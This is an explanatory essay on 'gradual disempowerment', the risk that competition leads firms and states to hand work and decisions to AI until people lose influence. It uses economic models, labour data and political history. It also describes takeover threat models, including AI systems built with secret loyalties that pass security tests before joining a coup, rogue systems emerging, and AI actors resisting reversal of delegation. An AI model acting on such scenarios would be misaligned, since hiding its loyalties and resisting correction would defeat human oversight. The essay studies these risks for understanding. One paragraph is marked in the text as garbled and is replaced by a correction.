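# Gradual disempowerment: could competition make humans subordinate to AI, and what does biological parasitism tell us?

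## What gradual disempowerment means

Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose control of their economies, governments and cultures to artificial intelligence a little at a time, without any machine rebelling or anyone deciding that it should happen. Suppose an insurance company employs two hundred people to review the claims decisions that an AI system drafts. A rival stops reviewing its own system's drafts. Its decisions now take minutes, its premiums fall, and its error rate stays about the same. Managers at the first company would rather keep their reviewers, but they are losing customers and can no longer afford human review, so they let the AI system decide small claims alone and, a year later, large ones.

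One insurer doing this is a business matter, and possibly an improvement. The larger claim is that if banks, ministries, newspapers and armies did the same for the same reason, people's work, votes and spending would have less and less effect on how these institutions behaved, until people could no longer win that influence back.

Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step and eventually irreversible loss of human influence over the systems people depend on, and it requires no sudden takeover. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and three colleagues named the idea in a January 2025 paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, and presented a version at a machine-learning conference that year as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that incremental improvements in AI are enough, without any coordinated attempt by AIs to seize power, because AI becomes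 the more competitive choice in almost every role that people now fill, from paid work to companionship. They contrast this with the more familiar picture of AI catastrophe, in which a system's abilities jump and it outmanoeuvres its makers. They regard the end state as an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

The concern is that humans will have less influence than they do now, and their influence now is already limited. For example, a majority of citizens who want a particular company to shut down a data centre can't reliably make it do so, because the company has legal rights, but few would call those citizens disempowered. "Gradual" is also relative. Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, compares it to "slow takeoff", the field's term for a rise of powerful AI that is slow only compared with scenarios where it happens almost at once.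 A loss of influence over five or ten years could count as gradual.

Others had described similar ideas earlier. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes society increasingly good at getting what it can measure, at the expense of what it can't. In 2021 Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, imagined a web of automated companies that trade with one another until people can no longer understand or stop what they do.

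The idea reached a general audience later. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* appeared on 19 October 2026 and opened with the digital assistants that Meta, Google and OpenAI had been releasing almost daily. By then companies could buy AI systems that do long, complex work, and Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*, thought that AI able to do all remote work might or might not arrive within a year. That November, Patel (2026) hosted a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which even the more cautious side, the researcher Ege Erdil, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Managers and officials now face decisions about which work to hand over to AI.

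### The six claims

Kulveit and his colleagues build their case from six claims:

1. Governments, markets and other large systems shape people's future, and at present they serve human preferences tolerably well. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways: deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and without trying, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
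3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did, and so widen the gap.
5. Trouble in one system aggravates trouble in the others. A company can turn economic power into political influence, for instance, and use that influence to gain more economic power.
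6. If many systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable even to feed and protect themselves.

Most of what is new about gradual disempowerment concerns the influence that people exert without trying. A state that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them alive and reasonably content, whatever its leaders feel about them. Nobody has lived in a society without that need, so it is hard to judge how much people's welfare has depended on it.

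A reader can accept the definition and still doubt the six claims. In *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, written about a year after the paper, one of its authors acknowledges that the paper both introduced a concept and argued that it could come true and be catastrophic, and that people have since confused the two. *Consider Tabooing Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, makes the related complaint that many people use the phrase for any scenario in which humans lose power slowly, while their readers think of the paper's specific argument. As a result, people can seem to agree when they don't. Someone who expects robots to conquer the world in stages and someone who expects voters to hand it over peacefully can both say they fear gradual disempowerment, but they would want quite different precautions.

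### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Relative disempowerment means that people stay well off but have less and less control over how their society is run. Something similar happened to the British royal family, which kept its palaces, its income and the title of sovereign while ministers and Parliament took over governing. In a whole society, household incomes could double over twenty years while AI systems come to draft the laws, choose the investments and set the direction of research, with people approving decisions they no longer understand.

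Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure even basic needs. This could happen if automated firms, competing hard with one another, outbid every household for land, water and electricity. Farmland would then go to solar panels and data centres, and the price of food would rise beyond what most people could afford, even though no one intended to starve them.

Relative disempowerment is much more plausible. Tom Davidson, a researcher who reviewed the paper in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, asked for this sort of concrete case, in which competition gives someone a strong incentive to stop producing food or to pollute on a ruinous scale. When he worked through examples, he was not convinced that the pressures were strong. He also questions whether relative disempowerment is always a loss, arguing that if AI systems are competent and really pursue what people want, handing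 them decisions could increase people's effective control over outcomes. Kulveit and his colleagues would answer that relative disempowerment is dangerous because it can lead to the absolute kind, since people who no longer make the decisions are badly placed to object when the results stop suiting them.

### Four things it differs from

In a violent AI takeover, a system with aims of its own seizes power by force or deceit. Preventing that is largely a matter of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if alignment were solved. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, argued in an August 2025 interview that people could lose control of the future even if every AI system faithfully followed its operator's goals, because operators compete. *Ten different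 ways*, written by a co-author of the paper, places the two dangers on a spectrum, with careless handovers in the middle, and describes a combination as one of the most likely outcomes. In that scenario, competition drives companies to delegate and to race at the same time, they ignore the warning signs, and a rogue system emerges. An insurer that has dismissed its reviewers, for example, has nobody left to notice that its system has begun to misbehave.

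Whether people lose power whenever AI systems gain it is a separate question. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will acquire substantial power, and treats the claim that people would then lose power as one that needs an argument.

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone intending it, unlike a coup by people using AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes several routes to such a coup. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, so that they no longer need human supporters. The heads of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its systems, so that military robots pass their security tests and later carry out the coup. Senior insiders could also keep superhuman skill in weapons development, persuasion or hacking for themselves. Davidson allows that elites might instead leave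 markets and cultural change alone, and that this could strip everyone else of power as thoroughly as a coup would.

He doubts that disempowerment would reach the elites. Only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, so they could reach an agreement, and if alignment were solved, they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them. In notes he calls very rough, he guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He therefore treats the idea more as a useful way to think about those two dangers than as a separate one. His point about scope is stronger than his estimate, because most people could lose almost all their influence while a handful keep all of theirs. To a citizen who has lost all influence, it may matter little whether a machine or a shareholder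 now holds it, but the difference matters a good deal for policy because a legislature can tax or regulate a shareholder.

Mass unemployment would probably accompany gradual disempowerment, but either can occur alone. A person without a wage may still vote, own shares and draw a pension. Davidson notes that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Conversely, the insurer could keep all two hundred reviewers employed but have them approve the system's decisions too quickly to read them, so the system would settle the claims.

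People have long relied on tools that they could neither build nor repair. Calculators took over accountants' arithmetic, but accountants still decided what to calculate. AI, by contrast, is general enough to occupy roles that only people used to hold, such as tutor, friend and therapist, as Pillay (2026) observes in *TIME*. When a narrow tool takes over a task, people move to the tasks around it, including checking the tool, but a sufficiently general system can take over those too. *Ten different ways* adds that distrust sets no natural limit to this, because people will delegate to a system they consider unreliable if it is skilled enough and their rivals are using it.

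Some people use "gradual disempowerment" to mean loss of skill, as when students who lean on AI stop thinking critically. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has called this the WALL-E problem, after the film in which machines look after idle humans. The same co-author does not see why loss of skill must lead to total disempowerment. That doubt seems fair, because people can lack a skill and still have authority over those who have it, as when a minister who cannot do long division dismisses the head of the treasury.

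### A democracy where elections continue

In 2026, participants in an online forum debated where gradual disempowerment ends and a coup begins. The debate followed Kulveit's essay *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, about ideas that might spread among AI systems and act as parasites on people. One participant, who lives in Belgium, described what would protect him once his labour was worthless. The police would arrest any person, or disable any robot, that tried to kill him or take his property. His savings would pay dividends. A government that stopped protecting property or paying welfare would lose the next election. He agreed that all of this could fail, but only if somebody overthrew the government or cancelled the vote, and people had worried about coups and takeovers long before 2025. He proposed keeping the term "gradual disempowerment" for cases in which nobody ever overthrows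 the Belgian government and multi-party elections continue every four years.

Kulveit lists several routes that meet this condition. People might come to believe that AI systems are humanity's rightful successors and give the systems their wealth. They might "merge" with AI in a way that leaves them puppets, or retreat into machines that supply pleasant experiences. An AI-mediated culture might gradually restrict their freedom in the name of preventing harm. The essay's title refers to events in southern Africa that began in 1856, when a young Xhosa woman prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and some 40,000 people starved. Kulveit remarks that they would have chosen to kill the cattle if they had held a vote.

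The Belgian participant accepted that these routes fit his definition but denied that they amount to a catastrophe. He saw them as cases of people using their resources badly, which people already do to very different degrees.

Another participant described citizens who keep voting but can no longer understand the economy or how anyone would fight a war. Judging this case would not depend on my taste.

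(Correction: the paragraph just above came out garbled. The next one replaces it.)

Another participant described a harder case. Citizens no longer understand the real economy, the newest technology or how anyone would fight a war, but they keep voting. Each time they vote to let AI systems "do more with less supervision", they get richer and nothing bad happens. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, raised a similar possibility with Qureshi. She said that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and that an elite with vast AI workforces might get round them without a coup, leaving elections in place but meaningless. The Belgian test gives the wrong answer here if it counts the voters as safe, because they can no longer tell whether their votes or their dividends are still doing them any good.

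If a coup is the key step, whether the loss was gradual depends on when people stopped being able to prevent it. Suppose that until the morning of the coup, Belgian voters could have ordered the systems shut off, and soldiers and engineers would have obeyed. That loss is sudden. Suppose instead that the army and the civil service had automated over the previous decade to save money, and that people could no longer stop an order by refusing to carry it out. The plotters would still be guilty of a coup, but the decisive loss would have come earlier, through a series of procurement decisions. The Belgian participant is right that warnings about coups are old, but his safeguards consist largely of people who might refuse orders, and delegation can remove those people while every election still takes place on time.

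### Dependence and subordination

People depend on something when they cannot do without it, or cannot give it up without unbearable losses. They are subordinate when they are subject to decisions that they cannot make themselves and cannot hold the decision-maker accountable for. People discussing AI often treat dependence and subordination as the same, though each occurs without the other.

Depending on AI is different from being subordinate to it, and either can happen without the other. A hospital could reach the point where it cannot read its scans without AI, while its doctors still choose the system, overrule it and replace it when it performs badly. The hospital would depend on AI but remain in charge, much as a person with diabetes may depend on insulin for life without being controlled by it. Conversely, an employer's software might reject a job applicant who has never used AI and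 does not need it, with no reason given and no chance to appeal. The applicant does not depend on AI but is still subordinate, at least in this one matter.

Dependence becomes dangerous when it runs in only one direction. People depend on the economy and the state, which now also depend on people. The six claims are based on what happens when AI ends the economy's and the state's dependence on people. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined that people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees". People would have no other options, and the collective system would be powerful enough to stop them from taking the work back. By then, almost all the actors in the world would be AI systems that did not want the change reversed.

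## Why competition pushes firms to hand work to AI

In the opening example, an insurer stopped reviewing its AI system's decisions because a rival had already done so and was taking its customers. The same thing could happen across a whole economy only if AI can replace people in most kinds of work, firms can copy it cheaply, delegating to it is profitable, and firms that refuse to delegate lose business until they shrink or delegate too.

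Many economists doubt that AI will replace people in most work, because people have kept finding new tasks through two centuries of automation. The essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* defends this view, arguing that new human tasks have so far appeared faster than machines have replaced old ones. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a reason why this might not continue. They break work down into very small mental operations and argue that new jobs only recombine these operations. For example, someone who writes instructions for AI systems decides what output they want, types a request, reads the result and tries again, all of which people did before such systems existed. If AI can perform the underlying operations, it can do a new job as soon as the job appears.

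### Four pressures on employers

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures that would lead firms to delegate to AI, the most direct of which is competition. They expect AI systems to become better and faster than managers at choosing investments, suppliers and stock levels, so a firm that insists on strict human oversight would make slower and worse decisions.

Firms also face pressure to use AI because they can expand it faster than a human workforce. An insurer that wants another experienced underwriter has to hire one or spend years training one, but it can add a copy of an AI underwriter by paying for more computing power. The copy can also work through the night. Investors who want a business to grow quickly therefore have a reason to prefer one that depends less on people.

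Gaps in regulation also give firms a reason to choose AI over people. An employer must provide its staff with a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, and the state taxes their pay. Few equivalent costs apply to an AI system that does the same job. In some trades, however, the law restricts AI more heavily than people, as when a prescription requires a doctor's signature.

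The last pressure, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, can take effect before the AI is ready. Suppose a student is deciding whether to spend ten years training as a radiologist, and a hospital is deciding whether to fund the training post. If both expect AI to read scans by the time the training ends, the student will choose another career and the hospital won't fund the post. Ten years later the hospital has too few radiologists and must buy the AI system, even if it is less capable than expected.

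### A game between two insurers

Competition can push firms to delegate work to AI even when they would all prefer that none did. Suppose two insurers, Alder and Birch, each earn $10 million a year while both employ people to review claims. If only Alder delegates this work, it cuts its premiums and takes many of Birch's customers, so Alder earns $14 million and Birch earns $4 million. If both delegate, neither takes customers from the other, price cuts use up the savings, and each earns $7 million.

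| | Birch keeps review | Birch delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder keeps review** | Alder 10, Birch 10 | Alder 4, Birch 14 |
| **Alder delegates** | Alder 14, Birch 4 | Alder 7, Birch 7 |

Delegating raises Alder's profit whatever Birch does, from 10 to 14 if Birch keeps its reviewers and from 4 to 7 if Birch delegates too. Birch's managers face the same choice, so both firms delegate and each earns 7, when each could have earned 10 if both had kept their reviewers. Promising each other to keep the reviewers would not help unless someone could penalise a firm for breaking the promise, because each would earn more by breaking it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

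The insurers end up worse off, but their customers may not. Customers pay lower premiums, and if the AI system decides claims as well as the reviewers did, ordinary competition is working as it should. The public is worse off only if human review protected something customers could not judge when choosing an insurer, such as their chance of overturning a wrongful refusal.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) mathematically models a similar dilemma in which workers lose as well. Identical firms each choose what share of their tasks to automate. With the paper's illustrative figures, a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so automating it saves $70. The worker who loses the job recovers 30% of the income elsewhere and would have spent half of the lost $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If seven firms share the market equally, the firm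 that automated the task loses only $5 of those sales and its rivals lose the other $30.

Each firm therefore automates more than is good for the industry. Each additional task is harder to automate than the last, so firms eventually stop. With these figures, they stop at 65% of tasks, though their profits would be highest if they all stopped at 35%. A monopolist would stop at 35% because it would bear the whole loss of sales itself. More competitors and better AI both make the problem worse.

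The result reverses if laid-off workers move to better-paid jobs, because each firm's automation then brings its rivals more customers and all of them automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, since people who lost jobs in past waves of layoffs suffered large, lasting income losses. Their model supports the claim that firms can foresee a bad outcome and still be unable to avoid it. But the model is about jobs and spending, and a firm could automate 65% of its tasks while people still made all its important decisions.

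### How quickly delegating firms would spread

Firms that delegate work to AI could come to dominate a market just by growing faster, even if no other firm copied them. Suppose they start with 1% of the market, and their size relative to the other firms grows by 5% a year. The other firms together start out 99 times larger, so the two groups are level when 1.05^*t* = 99, which takes about 94 years. At 20% a year, it takes about 25.

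If delegating firms grew 5% a year faster than their rivals, people would have several generations to notice and respond. The time also depends on the firms' starting share. Starting from 10% of the market, they would reach half in about 45 years at that rate, or about 12 years if they grew 20% a year faster. In practice, managers copy successful rivals and investors move their money early, so delegation could spread much faster than the delegating firms grow.

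One experiment suggests that AI can give companies a large advantage, at least when they are young. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning gave some of 515 high-growth startups information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest. However, using AI in more places doesn't necessarily mean letting it make decisions, and a single jump in a startup's revenue doesn't show that an established insurer could sustain a growth advantage for decades.

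Selection among firms could also override what their owners want. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, reasons that firms grow mainly by reinvesting the earnings left after they pay wages, taxes, dividends and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. In a market with very advanced AI and few legal limits, firms that kept the most earnings would outgrow the others, including those that paid dividends, so even owning shares might not protect people. Pueyo presents this as a thought experiment about an extreme case. Shareholders today can dismiss managers who stop paying them, and a tax that falls on every competitor gives none of them an advantage.

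### Comparative advantage and a ten-cent wage

Economists often reply that people will always be able to find work because of comparative advantage. A surgeon may type faster than her secretary, but she still employs the secretary because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't operate. Both are better off if each does the work where their advantage is greatest or their disadvantage smallest. In the same way, people could be worse than AI at everything and still have something to trade.

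But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage anyone could live on. Suppose AI labour costs $1 an hour and does ten times as much work per hour as a person. An employer can then get an hour's worth of human work from AI for 10 cents, so no employer will pay a person more than 10 cents an hour. The person can still find a job, and both sides gain, but a ten-hour day earns at most $1, which won't buy enough food.

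This calculation assumes that the supply of AI labour can expand freely. The secretary earns a living because the surgeon's hours are scarce, and AI time could be scarce too. If chips or electricity ran short and firms bid the price of AI labour up to $300 an hour, a person who did a tenth as much in an hour could earn up to $30. People's wages would then fall as new data centres eased the shortage.

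It also assumes that nobody will pay extra for human work. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a forum post, lists entertainment, professional sport and companionship as work that customers may specifically want people to do. But it also notes that people still keep horses for entertainment, though far fewer than before the car. Korinek and Suh call work that a society chooses to reserve for people, such as being a priest or judge, "nostalgic jobs". In their model, enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything, but a few thousand judges would not be enough to support everyone else's wages.

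Ten cents might also buy more than it does today, because AI would make many goods cheaper. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains why food might be an exception. Output depends on labour, on capital such as factories and roads, and on things that nobody can make more of, such as land. The essay expresses this with a standard formula:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*

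Here *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital and *W* is land. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. AI that can do any job counts as extra labour, so it lowers the wage, while better technology and more capital raise it.

With illustrative exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, a hundredfold increase in labour alone cuts wages by about 84%. If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages fall by only 37%, and a 58% improvement in technology would offset that fall. The dispute is therefore largely about whether technology can improve fast enough to offset the growing number of AI workers. The essay suggests that it might for many years, but not forever, because productivity has physical limits. Its guess is that there is about a one-in-three chance that wages fall below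 subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. These guesses are about wages alone, and people might still live on dividends, welfare or charity.

Katja Grace (2023) thinks people don't trade with ants because they have no way of telling ants what they want or what they would pay. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes, chasing other insects off crops and finding leaks inside walls. She estimates that a colony of a million ants would eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5, far less than a human cleaner charges. Some people argue that a sufficiently powerful AI would likewise not bother to trade with people, but AI systems and people can talk to each other, so that obstacle would not arise.

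Grace accepts that the comparison is less favourable to people in another respect, since ants can do things people can't, while AI may eventually be able to do everything people can. Her argument is a good reason to doubt that people would become completely useless to AI. It is a weaker reason to think they could earn a living, because a million ants can live on $3 a day and a person in a rich country can't.

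### Why wages could rise before they collapse

Wages might rise for years even as automation creates the conditions for a collapse. In Korinek and Suh's model, producing anything requires many tasks, and a shortage of one holds back the rest. At first, automation makes most tasks cheap and plentiful, so the tasks only people can do become more valuable and pay rises. As automation continues, workers who have lost other tasks crowd into the few that remain. Eventually there are more workers than those tasks need, some people have to compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of having a machine do the same work.

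Korinek and Suh simulated how automation at several speeds would affect wages. When machines took 20 years to master every task, wages rose slightly and then collapsed before automation was complete. When machines took five years, wages collapsed after about three. In a third simulation, AI automated many tasks quickly but a long series of harder ones remained. Wages collapsed and then began to recover in about the ninth year, once firms had built enough new equipment to make workers scarce again. If people never run out of harder tasks and automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever.

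*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes these outcomes as a race between automation, which lowers wages, and investment in the equipment people use in their remaining tasks, which raises them. Fixed resources make it harder for investment to keep wages rising. In a model where Korinek and Suh gave minerals a 10% share of the economy, wages peaked after about ten years, even though there was always some work that only people could do.

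Healthy wages today are therefore only weak evidence that people are safe. They aren't evidence of danger either, because wages also rise in the simulation where nothing goes wrong. Other measures, such as the share of tasks that still require people, would show earlier whether people are at risk.

### Pay and entry-level jobs in 2026

The labour share in the United States, the percentage of business output that goes to workers as pay and benefits, was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest since the series began in 1947.

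Most of the fall in labour's share of US national income happened before generative AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the share at 66.2% in late 1960 and mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers a speech in which the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dated the start of the decline to 2001. AI may have contributed to the latest percentage point or two, but the series alone can't show that. Productivity growth should have risen sharply if AI were replacing labour on a large scale, but output per hour had grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, close to the average of 2.2% since 1947.

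*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. It then used payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month to compare employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, with June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. The fall came mostly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals, and was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do tasks rather than to help with them.

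Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no such gap, and total employment at the firms in the sample rose by 6%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, employment trends in some of the exposed occupations already differed before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap.

Other studies have found weaker evidence that AI reduces young people's employment, and *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reviews several of them. One found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. Another, covering job advertisements in 110 economies, found that vacancies had fallen in occupations exposed to AI, but not significantly more for juniors than for senior staff. In Germany, the link between AI and young people's employment was not statistically significant after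 researchers controlled for remote work and the recession.

In the summer of 2026, Rost and Stephany also surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms about what they would do if they needed more staff for a long time. They told some managers, chosen at random, that the work was standardised, and told the others that it required judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was less willing to use AI in place of a new junior employee, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, and attached slightly more importance to human oversight. Managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of both junior and experienced staff, with the larger cut among juniors, although Rost and Stephany had predicted that they would expect AI to increase their hiring of experienced staff. Firms may act differently from their survey answers when a rival cuts its prices.

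### What happens when firms delegate

A field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba shows how a firm can gain from delegating work to AI while some customers get worse service. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed 680,676 customer-service chats from August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of 647 workers to supervise an AI agent that answered standard enquiries, while still handling the harder ones themselves. The other 345 workers answered all enquiries without the agent.

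Chats became shorter, and customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem. But they gave much lower ratings to the kinds of chat the AI agent handled. Supervisors did well when they took over because of a technical problem. When they took over because a customer was already angry, they sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Their pay may partly explain this, since Alibaba paid a quality bonus for the harder chats but only a flat rate for those it had assigned to the agent.

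Freed from routine enquiries, the workers gave more attention to the difficult ones, so average quality across all chats barely changed and service was faster overall. Alibaba began giving the system to all its workers the day after the experiment ended, a reasonable business decision similar to the insurer's. Still, the agent was eligible to handle fewer than one chat in ten, and people remained responsible for every one of them.

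Firms may also delegate because they overestimate the benefit. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with AI tools for programmers. Across three large trials with 4,867 developers, those with the tools completed 26% more tasks, and the least experienced gained most. In a smaller trial, 16 expert programmers working on software they knew well took 19% longer with tools from early 2025, though they had predicted being at least 20% faster. AI has improved greatly since then, so the slowdown matters less now than the mistaken forecast. A manager who believes that delegation benefits the firm will feel pressure to delegate whether or not it does.

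When firms delegate work to AI, their employees often become its supervisors. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an April 2026 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on more than 20 companies. Workers there spent more time overseeing automated systems and less operating processes by hand, with no consistent change in the skills they needed. These companies have not gone nearly as far as the insurer that dismissed its reviewers, but that insurer also began by having employees supervise automated work.

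Shoppers could delegate too, by letting an AI system choose products for them. Kulveit and colleagues count buying decisions among the main ways people steer the economy, so this could matter as much as delegation by firms. But shoppers are under less pressure to delegate than firms, which can go out of business if they don't.

### Who trains the next experts

If firms stop hiring juniors for simple work, they may later run short of the experienced people they still want. Rost and Stephany raise this problem, which has the same structure as the game between the insurers. Training a junior underwriter is expensive, and once she is skilled, a rival that trained nobody can offer her a higher salary. Juniors used to cover part of the training cost by doing simple tasks while they learned. When AI does those tasks for less, each insurer has more reason to leave the training to others. If all of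 them do so, none will have anyone who can check the AI system's decisions.

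## Whether people keep influence once their work is not needed

If the pressures on employers lead firms to need people for very little, those people would still be voters and customers, and some would be shareholders. Their remaining influence would depend on how much of their present influence comes from being needed.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit control, which people exert on purpose, from implicit control, which they have because an institution can't run without them. A hospital that treats its nurses badly enough will lose them and have to close wards, even if no nurse is trying to change its policy. The central premise of gradual disempowerment is that much of the influence people credit to votes and purchases comes from being needed.

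Some explicit control already depends on implicit control. A strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the boycotters have money to spend, which most people get from wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, so firms now have a strong reason to please households. They would have little reason to please a household that had lost its wages and had no other income.

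People keep their votes when they stop working, and a retired teacher's vote counts as much as a surgeon's. But votes are backed partly by officials and police who might refuse to serve a government that ignored an election, and automation can replace those people. A government today also risks losing the army's loyalty if it badly mistreats the families its soldiers come from, and Kulveit and colleagues expect automated forces to weaken this limit. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether votes would still give people influence if nothing else backed them up.

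### War, schools and the vote

The historical case for the premise begins with the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that "war makes states". European rulers who wanted to fight needed money and men, so they built the means to extract both from their subjects, and in doing so created national states without intending to. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Tilly's later work to claim that rulers who depended on their subjects had to become more responsive to them. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to offer them rights.

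Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on why elites agreed to share power. One reason is that economic growth often narrowed the gap between rich and poor, so the rich had less to fear from voters who wanted redistribution. Governments also traded political rights for military service, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars. Industrialists increasingly needed educated workers, too. Von Knebel is less convinced that rulers gave way because they feared armed citizens, since countries with more guns are not noticeably more democratic.

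Garfinkel's *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) uses a similar theory, from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, to predict how automation would affect democracy. In a farming society the rich own land, which a popular government can easily divide among the poor. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrial elites therefore had less to lose from democracy than landowners did, and more to lose from strikes and riots. Garfinkel expects automation to reverse both changes. Elites would no longer fear strikes, and a large class living on welfare would have strong reason to vote for radical redistribution.

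Historians and political scientists take Tilly's account seriously but dispute parts of it. Stuurman, in *A Millennium of European State Formation*, called it brilliant and firmly grounded in historical research. Karaman and Pamuk (2013) tested such theories and found that war affected states differently. Whether a state could raise the taxes it needed depended on how well its political regime suited its economy. *No Taxation without Administration* shows how modern tax systems could have arisen solely because governments got better at assessing people's wealth. A critic on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that most early modern rulers had more trouble getting others to cooperate than coercing them.

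These critics mostly disagree about how rulers raised money, and few would deny that rulers needed it. The argument is weaker when it assumes that people who are needed have influence. Plantation owners depended on enslaved workers, and the Soviet Union conscripted millions of soldiers without giving them a free vote. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can bear the consequences of refusing to work or fight.

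People may have needed leverage to win the vote without needing it to keep the vote. Von Knebel treats these as separate questions. He finds that democracies have lasted partly because they performed well. One study he cites found that national income per person rose by about 20% after countries became democratic. He expects automation to erode this advantage too, because AI could help a dictatorship process the mass of information that Soviet planners couldn't handle. But he acknowledges that modern democracy is too recent to supply much data, and Garfinkel warns that theories of its rise are very hard to confirm. The history makes it plausible that democracy would be less secure if states stopped needing their citizens, but we can't tell from it how much less.

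### States that live on oil

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its people. Such a government can pay for an army and buy the loyalty of powerful families without relying on taxpayers. Citizens who pay little tax also have less reason to get involved in politics.

Some writers expect AI to have the same effect on every rich country, and call this the "intelligence curse". As *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains, owners of capital could produce wealth by renting AI workers, much as an oil company does by pumping oil. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an early essay on the idea, stresses that besides the danger of inequality between people, society as a whole would have less incentive to care about people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's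 Economic Risks* (2026) concludes that legislatures should tax AI soon, while governments still have a reason to care what citizens want.

What the comparison predicts depends on why oil and dictatorship go together. If the cause is that the government doesn't need taxpayers, AI revenue should have a similar effect. But von Knebel describes another explanation, which is that oilfields can't be moved. Manufacturers can tolerate democracy because they can leave if voters tax them too heavily. Whoever controls an oilfield can't take it elsewhere, so they have more reason to keep control of the state. On that account, AI would threaten democracy most if its owners were tied to one place, for example by data centres they couldn't rebuild elsewhere.

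Political scientists also disagree about whether oil causes dictatorship. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that oil had no general tendency to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in the North Sea, and it has remained one. Most rich countries would likewise have elections and independent courts before they had large AI revenues. But Norway still taxes wages and staffs its ministries and army with Norwegians, so its experience doesn't show that a democracy can survive once it no longer needs its citizens' work.

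Oil states do not usually abandon their citizens either. Von Knebel notes that the Gulf monarchies provide services that help keep their rulers popular, and he thinks automated autocracies that did the same might be especially stable. The oil comparison is therefore better evidence for relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little say, than for absolute disempowerment.

### How losses spread

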